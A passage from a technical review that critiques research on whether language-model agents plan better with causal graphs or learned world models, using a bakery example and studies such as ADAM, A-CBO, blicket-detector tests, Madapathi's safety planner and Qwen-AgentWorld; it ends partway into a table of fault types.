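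4. ADAM removes the proposed requirements one at a time and repeats the action. If the expected item appears even once, ADAM deletes the arrow from the missing requirement. If it never appears within a fixed number of attempts, the arrow stays.
5. ADAM adds the surviving arrows to its graph, which a language model later uses to divide tasks into steps.

For example, the language model may propose that making planks requires a log and a crafting table. ADAM keeps the arrow from the log to the planks because no planks appear without a log, but deletes the arrow from the table because planks still appear without one.

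The fourth step can go wrong in two ways. First, some actions fail by chance, which can make an unnecessary item look necessary. If an action works half the time, five attempts in a row will all fail about 3% of the time. Second, the step can fail when either of two items would do. If the bakery had two ovens, removing either one alone would not affect the bread. Applying the rule literally would delete both arrows, and the graph would show that bread needs no oven. ADAM avoids this only if the language model proposes just one of the two.

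Yu and Lu measured the accuracy of each learned graph by counting the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph. A graph with no arrows scores 32. They compared ADAM with language-model agents that analysed the results of their actions but ran no such tests. They also tried the agents with and without two simplifications: ruling out causes that come after their effects, and analysing one action at a time instead of the whole graph.

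| Agent | Errors without the simplifications | Errors with them |
|---|---|---|
| ADAM | 19 | 2 |
| Reflexion | 24 | 4 |
| AutoGPT | 24 | 4 |
| ReAct | not given | 5 |

The simplifications removed 17 to 20 errors. Once they were in place, the experiments made a difference of only two or three errors, about as much as the count varied between runs.

Experiments did more for speed and reliability. *Adam* (Yu and Lu, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives figures for actions that collect materials, where the records are noisiest. With GPT-4-turbo as its language model, ADAM learned what such an action requires in an average of 3.5 steps and always succeeded. Without experiments, it took an average of 15.4 steps, counting each failure as 20, and succeeded 77% of the time.

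ADAM's results also depended on the language model. With GPT-4-turbo, it found the right causes for all 35 actions under both the original and the altered recipes. GPT-4-turbo's proposals contained almost no superfluous items, so the experiments mostly confirmed them. Llama-2-70B succeeded on 23 actions with the original recipes and 16 with the altered ones. A smaller Llama-2 model that Yu and Lu had trained on Minecraft's recipes knew the usual recipes, but this did little to make up for its weaker ability to interpret the records, and it succeeded on only 5 actions with the original recipes and none with the altered ones.

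In the ordinary game, ADAM averaged 68 steps to get a diamond, compared with 75 for a version of Voyager that was told to look for diamonds. Each agent had only three runs, so this difference means little. ADAM needed 34 steps when it ran its trials in parallel, which accounts for the 2.2-fold speedup that Yu and Lu report. Voyager was faster at simple tasks, making a wooden tool in 7 or 8 steps, while ADAM took 12 even with parallel trials.

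ADAM's advantage was clearest with altered recipes, where general knowledge of Minecraft was misleading. It obtained diamonds in two of three runs, while none of the other agents made even an iron tool within 200 steps. Voyager's outdated error messages may have widened the gap.

ADAM gets considerable help from its prompt, although Yu and Lu describe it as learning its graph from scratch. The prompt names the items and includes the facts that smelting needs a furnace and crafting needs a crafting table. The experiments also depend on restarting the game with any chosen inventory. The bakery's agent can't rerun Tuesday morning without flour or run ten versions of it in parallel.

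### How many trials does an agent need?

Song and Cai calculate how many trials are enough to find every true arrow between an agent's services. In each trial, the relevant intervention takes place with probability q, and if it does, the system detects its effect with probability r. A trial therefore reveals a true arrow with probability qr. The system accepts an arrow after one positive trial, so it misses a true arrow only if all N trials are negative, which has probability

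(1 − qr)ᴺ ≤ e^(−Nqr)

Adding this up over all true arrows gives Theorem 3. If there are E true arrows, and q and r are the lowest values for any of them, the system finds every arrow with probability at least 1 − δ as long as each arrow gets

N ≥ ln(E ÷ δ) ÷ (qr)

trials. With 20 arrows, a 5% allowance for failure, q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is ln(400) ÷ 0.1, or about 60 trials per arrow. The number of arrows matters little, since doubling it to 40 adds only 7 trials. Deliberate experiments make a much larger difference. If the agent carries out the intervention in every trial instead of waiting for it to occur, q rises to 1 and 12 trials are enough.

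The theorem limits missed arrows but does not limit false ones. Suppose an unrelated event looks like a response in 1% of trials. Over 60 trials, the chance of at least one such coincidence is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Ten services have 90 possible arrows between them. If 20 are real and the system tests all 90, it would on average accept about 32 of the 70 false ones, so most of the arrows in its graph would be false. More trials make this worse because each adds another chance of a coincidence.

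A stricter rule would help. If the system required three positive trials out of 100, it would accept a given false arrow about 8% of the time and would still have less than a 5% chance of missing any of the 20 true arrows. Song and Cai describe looking for responses that follow an action repeatedly and with a consistent delay, but their formal rule and theorem require only one positive trial.

Repetition also doesn't remove confounding, as the old manager's records showed. Song and Cai treat any action the agent takes as evidence similar to that from an intervention, even if the agent puts out the pavement sign only when it expects a crowd.

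In Song and Cai's tests, false arrows seem to have been less of a problem than this calculation suggests. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the system accepts. A score of 1 is perfect. In a simulation, the score rose from 0 to 0.889 as the system gathered more trials. In another test, the system processed 140 records of agents' behaviour for less than five cents and recovered the graph perfectly, while a method that used the raw records scored 0.308. Song and Cai do not report how often unrelated events looked like responses, so these scores may not carry over to noisier surroundings. (What false arrows do to a plan is a separate matter.)

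### Can a language model work out the graph by reasoning?

An agent may receive its evidence as a written summary of correlations. Corr2Cause, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether language models can draw causal conclusions from such summaries. The variables have names like A and B, so models can't rely on general knowledge. Suppose A, B and C all correlate with one another, but A and C are independent once B is known. It does not follow that A causes B, because the evidence fits both a chain, where A causes B and B causes C, and a fork, where B causes both A and C.

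*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored an F1 of only 29.1 out of 100 on this benchmark when asked directly. A small LLaMA model trained on about 200,000 similar questions reached 92.0, but models trained this way do much worse when only the variable names change.

Roy and Parbhoo argue that such failures follow from how language models learn. Their "obstruction theorem" describes a model that represents each question and answer as a list of numbers and scores the answer with a weighted sum of them. Let B be the maximum overall size of the weights and κ the maximum size of the list. Let δ measure how differently the model represents two competing answers, with 0 meaning no difference. Then

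score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

If the model represents the two answers almost identically, their scores must also be almost the same, unless the weights are very large. The proof also requires both lists to have the same overall size, a condition Roy and Parbhoo do not state. They estimate that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² for a graph with d variables, because the question grows longer while the decisive detail stays short. Going from 6 variables to 24 would then cut the largest possible gap between the scores to a quarter.

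The theorem applies to a simplified account of training called the lazy regime, in which a network keeps nearly the same internal features and only learns to weight them differently. Real language models can learn new features, and Roy and Parbhoo leave open whether this would overcome the obstacle. A similar bound would apply to a long contract in which a single "not" reverses the meaning, yet language models often read such contracts correctly. The theorem may help explain why some training methods struggle, but it doesn't show that language models can't do causal discovery.

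Roy and Parbhoo's main illustration is also mistaken. It compares a chain and a fork that are Markov equivalent, as they acknowledge in their overview diagram and appendix. Yet they also say that the two graphs are not equivalent, and that the graphs produce the same written evidence but call for opposite answers. In Corr2Cause, the correct answer depends on what holds in every graph that fits the evidence, so the same evidence and the same question always have the same answer. If the task were instead to identify which of the two graphs is true, no method could do it, however it was trained, because the evidence doesn't contain enough information to distinguish them.

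Their proposed remedy, A-CBO, gives the language model a smaller job:

1. The language model reads the evidence and proposes several candidate graphs, which all start with the same probability.
2. A program works out what each graph implies about single interventions, such as whether C changes if someone sets A. It picks the question that is expected to reduce the uncertainty most.
3. The language model answers this question three times, and the majority answer counts.
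4. The program multiplies the probability of each graph by 0.9 if the graph agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. The program repeats this for up to 20 rounds, or until one graph is almost certain.

If the chain and the fork are the only candidates, one "yes" to the question about A and C raises the chain's probability from 50% to 90%, and a second "yes" raises it to almost 99%.

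The language model only predicts what would happen, using the same written evidence, and no experiment is run. If that evidence fits both the chain and the fork, the model's answer about A and C is a guess, and repeating the question raises the program's confidence without adding information. Roy and Parbhoo's proof of convergence depends on the assumption that the model answers correctly more than half the time.

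The convergence theorem is also wrong as stated. With eight candidate graphs and answers that are 99% reliable, its formula gives at least a 92% chance of finding the right graph after one question. But one yes-or-no answer can only divide the eight graphs into two groups, so even perfect answers would require at least three questions.

On Corr2Cause, A-CBO raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 and that of LLaMA-7B from 26.8 to 72.6, compared with asking the same models directly. The improvement may come from writing down candidate graphs, asking many small questions and leaving the bookkeeping to a program. Roy and Parbhoo cite other studies in which models improved when prompts led them through the steps of a standard discovery algorithm. They did not test a version of A-CBO that asked about correlations instead of interventions, so their results don't show whether the interventions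 mattered.

Roy and Parbhoo also built a larger benchmark, with 18,000 test questions about graphs of 7 to 24 variables. A-CBO with GLM-5.1 averaged 86.0% in one of their tables and 83.2% in another, while a RoBERTa model trained on 1.3 million examples averaged 52.2%. But the correct answer to every test question is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. The benchmark measures how readily a method rejects causal claims, and doesn't test whether it also rejects true ones.

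This may also explain why the trained model did worse on larger graphs, falling from 69.7% on the smallest to 35.1% on the largest. The share of "yes" answers in the whole dataset rises from 16% for 7 variables to 46% for 18 or more. A model that learned to answer "yes" more often for large graphs would lose accuracy on a test where the correct answer is never "yes", even if its reasoning were no worse.

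A-CBO's program could be more useful with real experiments. In the bakery, it could calculate that putting out the sign would best distinguish between the remaining graphs, and the agent could then do so and count the customers.

### Finding out what sets off a machine

Psychologists study how children learn about causes with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Any one blicket is enough under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires all of them together. Researchers have recently given the same task to language models, which choose what to test and see the result of each test.

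Suppose two of four objects are blickets. Under an "or" rule, testing each object alone identifies both blickets in four tests. Under an "and" rule, the machine stays dark in all four of those tests, which reveals little. It is then more efficient to test all the objects except one, leaving out a different object each time. The machine stays dark only when a blicket is missing, so four of these tests identify both. ADAM also removes one item at a time, which suits "and" rules because removing any required item changes the result. The method fails when either of two items would do, because removing one leaves the other to produce the same result.

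A 2025 study by GX-Chen and colleagues found that language-model agents reliably identified "or" rules but failed on "and" rules, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026). Adults had shown the same bias in earlier experiments, while young children were more open to "and" rules.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with adults who could choose their own tests. To succeed, a learner had to name both the right objects, out of four, and the right rule. For each rule, the study included 51 adults and 24 runs of each model.

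| Learner | Success with "and" rules | Success with "or" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Everyone did worse with "and" rules, but the gap varied greatly. GPT-5 had almost no gap and did better than the average adult, while DeepSeek Reasoner solved every "or" problem and only a third of the "and" problems. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top humans" on "and" rules, but they defined top humans as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. In successful attempts at "and" rules, adults averaged 11.2 tests and GPT-5 averaged 10.4, somewhat more than the eight described above.

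Some adults in the experiment only watched tests that another participant had chosen. Under "and" rules they identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for the people who had chosen the tests, although both groups saw the same results. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests instead, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people benefit from seeing the outcomes of tests they chose themselves. They did not run these comparisons with language models, which may be better than people at using others' experiments.

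By 2026, the simplest version of the task was too easy for some models. Alderete and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always solved both "and" and "or" problems, even without extra support. They told the model in advance that these were the two possible rules, whereas the adults in the other study learned this only after they finished testing.

Alderete and colleagues then made the task harder by changing the rule partway through. At first the machine needed two particular objects. After it had lit up a set number of times, it silently switched to needing three objects together, out of five in all. They compared the plain model with two kinds of scaffolding, meaning extra structure around a language model:

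- The first guided the model through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating its hypotheses and verifying its answer.
- The second added a smaller model that monitored the conversation. If an established rule seemed to have stopped working, the monitor told the agent and added a stage for investigating the change.

Each version had 50 runs. The first column of figures covers only the runs in which the agent saw evidence from after the change, while the other two cover all 50.

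| Version | Correct after seeing evidence of the change | Stopped right at the change | Correct in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 73% | 14% | 70% |
| Four stages | 94% | 28% | 68% |
| Four stages and monitor | 95% | 6% | 90% |

The stages helped the agent find the new rule by making it test combinations systematically. Whenever the plain model answered wrongly after seeing the change, it named all five objects. But the stages also made the agent more likely to trigger the change and then answer before seeing that the old rule had stopped working. The monitor largely prevented this.

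The monitor could detect a changed rule because its designers had included that possibility. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that the system selects from ready-made ideas and does not generate new ones. They also devised the measure in the first column of figures after seeing earlier results, though they then applied it to all their experiments.

The scaffolding made no reliable difference in two other versions of the task, even though the monitor included ready-made hypotheses for both. When the order of the objects mattered, the plain model succeeded in 20% of runs and the full system in 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, every version of the system succeeded in 73% to 77% of runs. The monitor detected the randomness in 77% of these runs, but the agent had no systematic way to weigh repeated results. Testing each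 combination three times would help, since the right one would fail all three tests less than 3% of the time, but it would use up the agent's limited steps three times as fast.

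## Do agents with a graph do better than agents without one?

The tests of CausalPlan and of the learned simulator changed several things at once, so they couldn't isolate what a causal graph contributes. Two studies from 2026 come closer. Song and Cai compared language-model agents with and without a graph. Madapathi made the same comparison for learned world models in artificial systems, with no language models involved.

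### Household tasks and customer service

Song and Cai tested agents on ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks, and on the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools that, for example, look up or change an order. One agent had no world model, and another received the "true" graph, whose arrows Song and Cai had drawn themselves. A third used their full method, CausalCompose, which adds predictions and checks on proposed actions.

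| Agent | ALFWorld tasks completed | τ-bench retail tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.79% | 38.10% |
| True graph alone | 42.54% | 52.38% |
| Full method | 49.55% | 54.86% |

In ALFWorld, the agent given only the true graph completed 57 of 134 tasks, and the agent without a graph completed 56, so nearly all of the full method's 8-point lead must come from something else. In retail, by contrast, the graph alone accounts for 14 points of the 17-point lead.

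The retail result would be the best evidence for the graph if the sample were large enough. Song and Cai don't state how many tasks they used, but 38.10% and 52.38% are exactly 8 and 11 out of 21, and many of their other τ-bench rates are multiples of 1/21 or 1/20. If there were 21 tasks, the agent with the graph completed only three more than the agent without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then run from about −16 to +44 percentage points, so the graph might even do harm. The percentages also fit larger multiples of 21, such as 105 tasks, for which the interval would be about 1 to 28 points. An experiment would need about 190 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points, though comparing the agents task by task could reduce that number.

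The full method's scores are harder to interpret because 49.55% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 134, nor 54.86% to a whole number out of 21. The scores may be averages over several runs or come from a different set of tasks. Even if the full method attempted 134 ALFWorld tasks, the interval for its lead over the agent with no world model would run from about −4 to +20 points.

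The graph may matter less in ALFWorld because the environment has no confounding. Its rules are fixed, and no hidden variable affects both the agent's choices and their results. According to Song and Cai's theorems, a causal model predicts better than an observational one only where confounding exists. The graph can still remind the agent what each action requires, but a language model already knows that it has to open a fridge before putting an apple inside.

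### What prompts and checks add

Whether a graph helps can depend on how the prompt presents it. In one of Song and Cai's tests, agents with the true graph succeeded 45% of the time, and 75% of the time when the prompt also highlighted the current goal. The agents had the true graph in both conditions, so the 30-point rise came from the wording. That rise is about twice the graph's apparent benefit in retail.

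This result is uncertain too. If the rates represent 9 and 15 successes out of 20, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if highlighting made no difference.

An earlier version of the paper was more cautious about written graphs than the current one. It reported that agents working through stories and dialogues often ignored plain lists of arrows, while agents with structured tools could use them directly. It advised against giving an agent a bare list unless the prompt draws attention to the relevant arrows or a program uses them. It also described most of the language-model results as single runs, useful for understanding how agents use causal information but not for measuring how much it helps. The current abstract says that causal structure "consistently improves" planning, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of one task in 134.

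The two versions may be consistent on retail. In a customer-service task, the agent talks to a customer but also calls tools with definite prerequisites. For example, it has to find an order before changing it. The graph could help with the tool calls even if the agent ignored it during the conversation.

The checks may also have helped for reasons that have little to do with causation, since blocking an impossible action saves a step whether the rule came from a causal graph or a manual. Measuring how much of the full method's gain depends on the graph would require running the same checks and rules without the causal predictions.

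### Predicting side effects in artificial systems

We can learn less about language-model agents from Madapathi's study, but more about graphs. It uses computer-generated systems whose true graph and mechanisms are known, so the experimenter can calculate the consequences of every action.

Five of the systems have 10 variables and two have 20. Each variable's next value depends on the present values of its direct causes, plus a little random noise. The world models learned from 10,000 steps of a system's history. In about half the steps, one randomly chosen variable was set to a random value. Because these choices were random, there was no confounding for a graph to correct.

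A planner then used each world model to choose among six actions. In bakery terms, the task resembles increasing the number of loaves without letting cash fall too low over the next three days:

1. The planner simulates three steps for each action.
2. It discards every action that would push a chosen safety variable past its limit.
3. It picks the remaining action with the best predicted result for a separate goal variable.
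4. If no action looks safe, it does nothing. This was the right choice in a quarter of the 300 test situations for each system.

The safety variable was always the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner usually had to foresee an indirect effect.

The graph-based model has a small neural network for each variable. It starts with every possible arrow, and training penalizes each one it keeps, so it drops those that don't improve its predictions. It recovered the true graph exactly in all 15 runs with 10 variables. With 20 variables, it missed two to four of the 56 or 66 arrows and added no false ones. It was compared with three models without a graph: a single network that works on a compressed version of the state, a model with a memory unit in the style of the Dreamer family of game-playing agents, and a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

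### The normalised violation score

Some systems are harder to keep safe than others, so the raw share of unsafe choices doesn't allow fair comparisons between them. Madapathi puts each planner's violation rate v on a scale between two reference planners:

score = (v − v_oracle) ÷ (v_none − v_oracle)

The oracle planner simulates the system with its true mechanisms. It still makes some unsafe choices because it starts from slightly inaccurate readings and can't foresee chance events. The other reference planner has no model and assumes that actions change nothing. A score of 0 means an agent does as well as the oracle, and a score of 1 means it does no better than the planner without a model.

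In one system, the oracle made unsafe choices 3.7% of the time, the planner without a model 37.7%, and the graph-based planner 7.6%. The graph-based planner's score is (7.6 − 3.7) ÷ (37.7 − 3.7), or about 0.11. In another system, the three rates were 12.7%, 27.3% and 18.9%, in the same order, for a score of about 0.42.

The next table gives average scores, where lower is safer. For the competing models, it shows their best results, which use a correction that Madapathi calls a "do-wrapper". The wrapper predicts the next state as if nobody had acted, then overwrites the variable that the action sets. Without it, the models would have to learn from data that setting a variable to 5 makes it 5.

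| Test | Graph-based model | Same model, keeping every arrow | Best rival | Same model, given the true graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, one set at a time | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 variables, two set at once | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 20 variables, one set at a time | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 20 variables, two set at once | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The graph-based model's advantage is clearest for pairs of actions, which never occurred in training. With 10 variables, it was safer than each rival in at least 13 of 15 paired runs. If the bakery's agent has learned how flour affects loaves and how advertising affects demand, it can predict the effect of changing both. A single network trained on only one change at a time has to extrapolate to the combined effect.

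The other gaps are less certain. With 10 variables and single actions, the graph-based model was safer than its best rival in only 8 of 15 runs, and Madapathi treats the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 as noise. The gap between 0.41 and 0.53 comes almost entirely from one of the two larger systems, where the graph-based planner made unsafe choices 21.3% of the time and its best rival 23.8%. In the other system, the rates were 14.9% and 15.1%. The normalised score magnifies the 2.5-point difference in the first system because only 11 percentage points separate the two reference planners there.

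The second column of figures comes closest to isolating the graph's effect. It shows a version of the model that also has a separate network for each variable but, without the penalty, keeps almost every arrow. In three of the four tests, this version scores nearly the same as the best rival. Most of the full model's advantage in those tests therefore seems to come from leaving out arrows between variables that don't affect each other.

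After only 500 training steps, the graph-based model hadn't removed any arrows from its graph, so the graph wasn't yet useful. Yet the model still led the best corrected rival by about 0.08 on unseen pairs of actions. With so little data, the advantage must therefore come from learning each variable's mechanism separately.

The do-wrapper correction also improved scores on the 10-variable systems, from 0.49 to 0.38 for the Dreamer-style model and from 0.45 to 0.36 for the Transformer (lower is better). Adding it requires knowing which variable an action sets, but not the rest of the graph.

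The graph-based model also predicted the state after three steps more accurately than the other models in all 396 paired comparisons, though it was not always safer. A better forecast changes the planner's choice only when it moves an action across the safety limit or changes which action looks best. Even with the true graph, the planner performed much worse than the oracle, so most of the remaining errors came from imprecise mechanisms and noisy readings.

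Madapathi also gave every model counterfactual data, which paired each training step with what a different action would have led to under the same chance events. Only a simulator can provide such pairs. With 20 variables, the graph-based model's score improved from 0.41 to 0.33 (lower is better). The models without a graph got no clear benefit, and some did worse.

These systems suit the graph-based model unusually well. The planner can observe every variable and has exact information about what each action sets, and the systems' mechanisms have the same general form as those in the model. Madapathi lists hidden variables and unknown action targets among the conditions still to test.

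### A graph over the wrong variables

An agent doesn't always know which variables matter, so a model may have to learn its own. Madapathi tested a version that first compresses the readings into a list of hidden numbers and then learns a graph over them. It scored 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20, worse than all the models without a graph.

An intervention then changes the wrong quantity. If the agent sets the third variable, the model sets its third hidden number, but nothing in the training makes the two correspond. In the bakery, the model's third number might be a mixture of flour and cash. Setting it to 30 would not mean having 30 kg of flour, and an arrow from it would not show the effects of flour. On average, the learned graph had about 8 wrong arrows with 10 variables and 62 with 20.

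Two variations support this explanation. When Madapathi applied the do-wrapper, which acts on the real variables, the score for 10 variables fell from 0.68 to 0.34 (lower is better). The hidden-variable model scored 0.35 when it kept every arrow, about half its score with a learned sparse graph. With counterfactual data and every arrow, it scored 0.20 for single actions, the study's best result on that test. Hidden variables can therefore work well, but imposing a sparse graph on them is risky if they don't match the things that actions change. The labelled images that Gkountouras and colleagues used for their learned simulator reduce this risk.

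### Why Madapathi withdrew a 36-fold safety claim

The first version of Madapathi's paper reported a much more impressive result. Its graph-based model made unsafe choices 0.5% of the time, compared with 18% for a Transformer. Madapathi later reran the experiments, found two faults and withdrew the claim.

The first fault was that the model learned an empty graph in every run. The paper measured accuracy by counting errors in the arrows, as in the tests of ADAM. The true graph had 8 arrows, so an empty graph scores 8 errors, a result that had looked good. Each arrow's strength started at the cut-off for keeping the arrow, and the penalties then pushed every strength below it.

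The other fault was in the task, where each action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable. A model only had to know that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2, and never had to trace an effect along an arrow. The unsafe values were also larger than any in the training data, and the Transformer had trouble with unfamiliar numbers. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values into the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. Two other models without a graph made no unsafe choices even with the original values, once the planner judged safety by their predictions for the real variables.

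So a model with an empty graph won a test that didn't require a graph. Any claim that a graph improved an agent's performance needs evidence both that the graph contained correct arrows and that the task couldn't be solved without them.

### Learning from millions of interactions

A language model can learn to predict the effects of actions from examples, without anyone writing down the causes and effects. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained one on more than 10 million records of agents and people using computers. The records cover seven kinds of environment: tool servers, web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The model predicts the text that the environment will return, given the history so far and the next action.

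Training had three stages. The model first learned from the interaction records and from specialist texts in fields such as law and medicine. It then learned from about 7,000 examples in which a language model reasons step by step before predicting. In the last stage, it trained on about 92,000 records, with rewards for good predictions. The rewards came mostly from a language model judge and partly from programs that checked for exact answers.

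The Qwen Team tested the model on 2,170 predictions, using records from benchmarks kept separate from the training data. A judge compared each prediction with what happened and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. This training raised the average score from 47.7 to 56.4 out of 100 for the version with 35 billion parameters, and from 54.7 to 58.7 for the version with 397 billion. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, just below the larger version.

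These scores are not percentages of correct predictions, and the overall lead over GPT-5.4 is tiny. The gains from training are better evidence because the models being compared have the same size and design. Scores were lowest on web search, where the best was 37.8, because the results depend on a constantly changing web.

Some of what the model learns carries over between environments. In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team applied the reward stage to terminal records alone. Scores rose by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.8 for search, 11.5 for software projects and 5.0 for tool servers. The Qwen Team concludes that the model learned general patterns, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. But the improvement in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may instead have learned to make better use of what it already knew, or to write answers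 that the judge prefers.

A world model of this kind can also serve as a practice ground. The Qwen Team used it to simulate about 4,000 environments for a general-purpose assistant, and trained a smaller agent in them. Two benchmarks measured the results:

| Training of the agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Practice in environments simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus, a general language model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
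| Practice in environments simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The simulator can also create difficulties on purpose, such as incomplete search results that force the agent to look further. An agent that practised with these reached 50.3% on search tasks, compared with 45.6% for one that practised with a live search engine. But the simulator worked well only if it received a detailed description of the starting state.

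This approach has a clear advantage where nobody could write the graph. A computer, for example, has thousands of files, programs and settings, and a command may affect any of them. The approach may also avoid much of the confounding that misled the bakery's agent, because the model predicts from a history that usually includes whatever prompted a command, such as an error message.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows that a model can make useful predictions without a written graph, but it does not compare its model with one that uses a causal graph, so it can't settle which is better. A model like this could be a poor fit for the bakery, because the rules for flour and oven time take only two lines of code, and no number of records from other computers would show what an advertisement does on this street.

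### When a better simulator does not help

Agents can perform worse with a world model than without one, although the Qwen Team argues that, in principle, an agent that can predict an action's result before taking it does at least as well as one that can't. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave a world model as a tool to agents built on vision-language models, which process images as well as text. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, they report that performance was often inconsistent, and sometimes up to 5% worse, when agents were allowed or required to use the simulation. The agents mainly struggled to decide when to simulate, interpret the predictions, and use them in later reasoning.

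The same difficulties could hide the value of a correct causal graph. If an agent with a graph does no better than one without, the graph may contain nothing new, or the agent may not be using it. Song and Cai's result with the highlighted goal suggests that agents sometimes don't use the graph.

### Checking an agent's predictions with a small model

The same two researchers also tested a combination of the approaches. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, paired a language-model agent with a small neural network that had learned how its surroundings change. They call a language model's own expectations an "agentic" world model and the trained network a "parametric" one. Their hybrid works as follows:

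1. For each possible action, the network predicts the next state, whether the action is allowed, how risky it is and how much it helps.
2. The language model reads a shortlist of these predictions, chooses an action and states what it expects to change.
3. A program compares the two sets of expected changes. It divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either.
4. If the agreement is low, the language model has to reconsider. If the chosen action looks too risky, it sees safer alternatives.

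Suppose the bakery's agent predicts that buying flour will change cash, flour and loaves, while the network predicts changes only to cash and flour. Two of the three items are in both sets, so the agreement is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. The agent may have left out the baking step between buying flour and having more loaves.

The tests covered workflows, chains of tools, repairs and resource allocation. Resource allocation is the most like the bakery. The agent assigns limited resources to competing jobs, can release them or escalate a problem, and has 5 to 15 steps to finish.

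| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by a simulated agent, all four kinds | 66.8% | 83.8% |
| Tasks completed by a real agent, all four kinds | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong predictions about the state, real agent, all four kinds | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Wrong predictions about the state, real agent, resource allocation | 17.0% | 4.6% |
| Tokens per task, real agent, resource allocation | 2,460 | 3,126 |

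The 17-point gain in the first row comes from a program that imitates a language-model agent. Song and Cai set its error rates to match only five runs of GPT-4o-mini, all on workflow tasks, and adjusted them by a fixed factor for the other three kinds of task. The program also determines at random whether the imitated agent responds correctly when the network contradicts it. The gain therefore depends on assumptions about how agents behave, and Song and Cai warn against treating the figures as estimates of real performance. In the same simulation, the network completed at most 62.5% of tasks when planning alone.

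With the real GPT-4o-mini, adding the network eliminated about four-fifths of the wrong predictions, but it increased the amount of text by 27% in the resource-allocation tasks. The agent already completed every task without the network. It sees the true state after each action, so it can correct a wrong prediction before choosing its next action. Better predictions would matter more if the agent had to commit to a long plan in advance or if its mistakes were hard to undo. In a live test on a different task, finding paths through a large collection of linked facts, the success rate rose slightly, from 83.3% to 87.2%.

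Both versions of the agent received a graph in the prompt, which listed every job or subtask and what it depended on. The comparison therefore measures what a second source of predictions adds when the agent already knows the dependencies, and doesn't isolate the value of a graph.

### Managing resources without a supplied graph

Two recent benchmarks, EcoGym and EnterpriseArena, come closer to the bakery's situation. Both test how language-model agents manage resources without being given a causal graph. Neither tests whether a graph would help, so the agents' results, good or bad, are not evidence about whether they need one.

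Such benchmarks would be a good place for a fairer experiment. The same agent could attempt the same tasks with four kinds of help:

| Help for the agent | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how well the agent manages alone |
| The facts behind the graph, in ordinary sentences | Shows the value of the information itself |
| The true graph | Shows whether arrows are more useful than sentences |
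| A graph of the same size with its arrows shuffled | Shows whether the agent benefits from correct arrows or only from a more structured prompt |

All four versions would need the same reminders about the goal and the same checks on proposed actions. Judging by the retail figures, each would also need about 200 tasks before anyone could trust a 14-point difference.

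## What happens to a plan when the graph is incomplete or false?

Song and Cai gave some of their agents the true graph, which is possible only when someone already knows it. In practice, an agent's graph will have gaps and mistakes. The damage to its plans depends less on how many arrows are wrong than on which arrows are wrong and whether the agent's own actions would expose the mistake.

### A plan that runs out of money

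The café's order for thirty loaves takes 10 kg of extra flour and three oven-hours, and the bakery starts with €20. Suppose each oven-hour also uses €4 of electricity, which the bakery prepays through a meter. The graph has no arrow from oven-hours to cash, so the agent's plan leaves out this cost.

| Action | Cash according to the plan | Actual cash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | €20 | €20 |
| Day 1: buy 10 kg of flour | €10 | €10 |
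| Day 1: bake for two hours | €10 | €2 |
| Day 2: bake for one hour | €10 | −€2, so the meter stops the oven |

The plan needs €10 for flour and €12 for electricity, which is €2 more than the €20 available. It fails on the second day, with 20 loaves finished and 5 kg of flour left over. Changing the order of the actions would not have helped. If the graph had included the arrow, the agent would have found the €2 gap on the first morning, when it could still have asked the café for a small deposit.

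If the electricity company sends a monthly bill instead, the bakery delivers all thirty loaves despite the missing arrow, and nothing seems wrong. If the café pays €0.80 a loaf and the flour for each loaf costs €0.50, the agent expects a profit of €9. Electricity adds €0.40 per loaf, so the bakery actually loses €3. The agent may accept many more such orders before the bill arrives.

### Ten kinds of fault

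| Fault | Bakery case | Effect on the plan | Would acting reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
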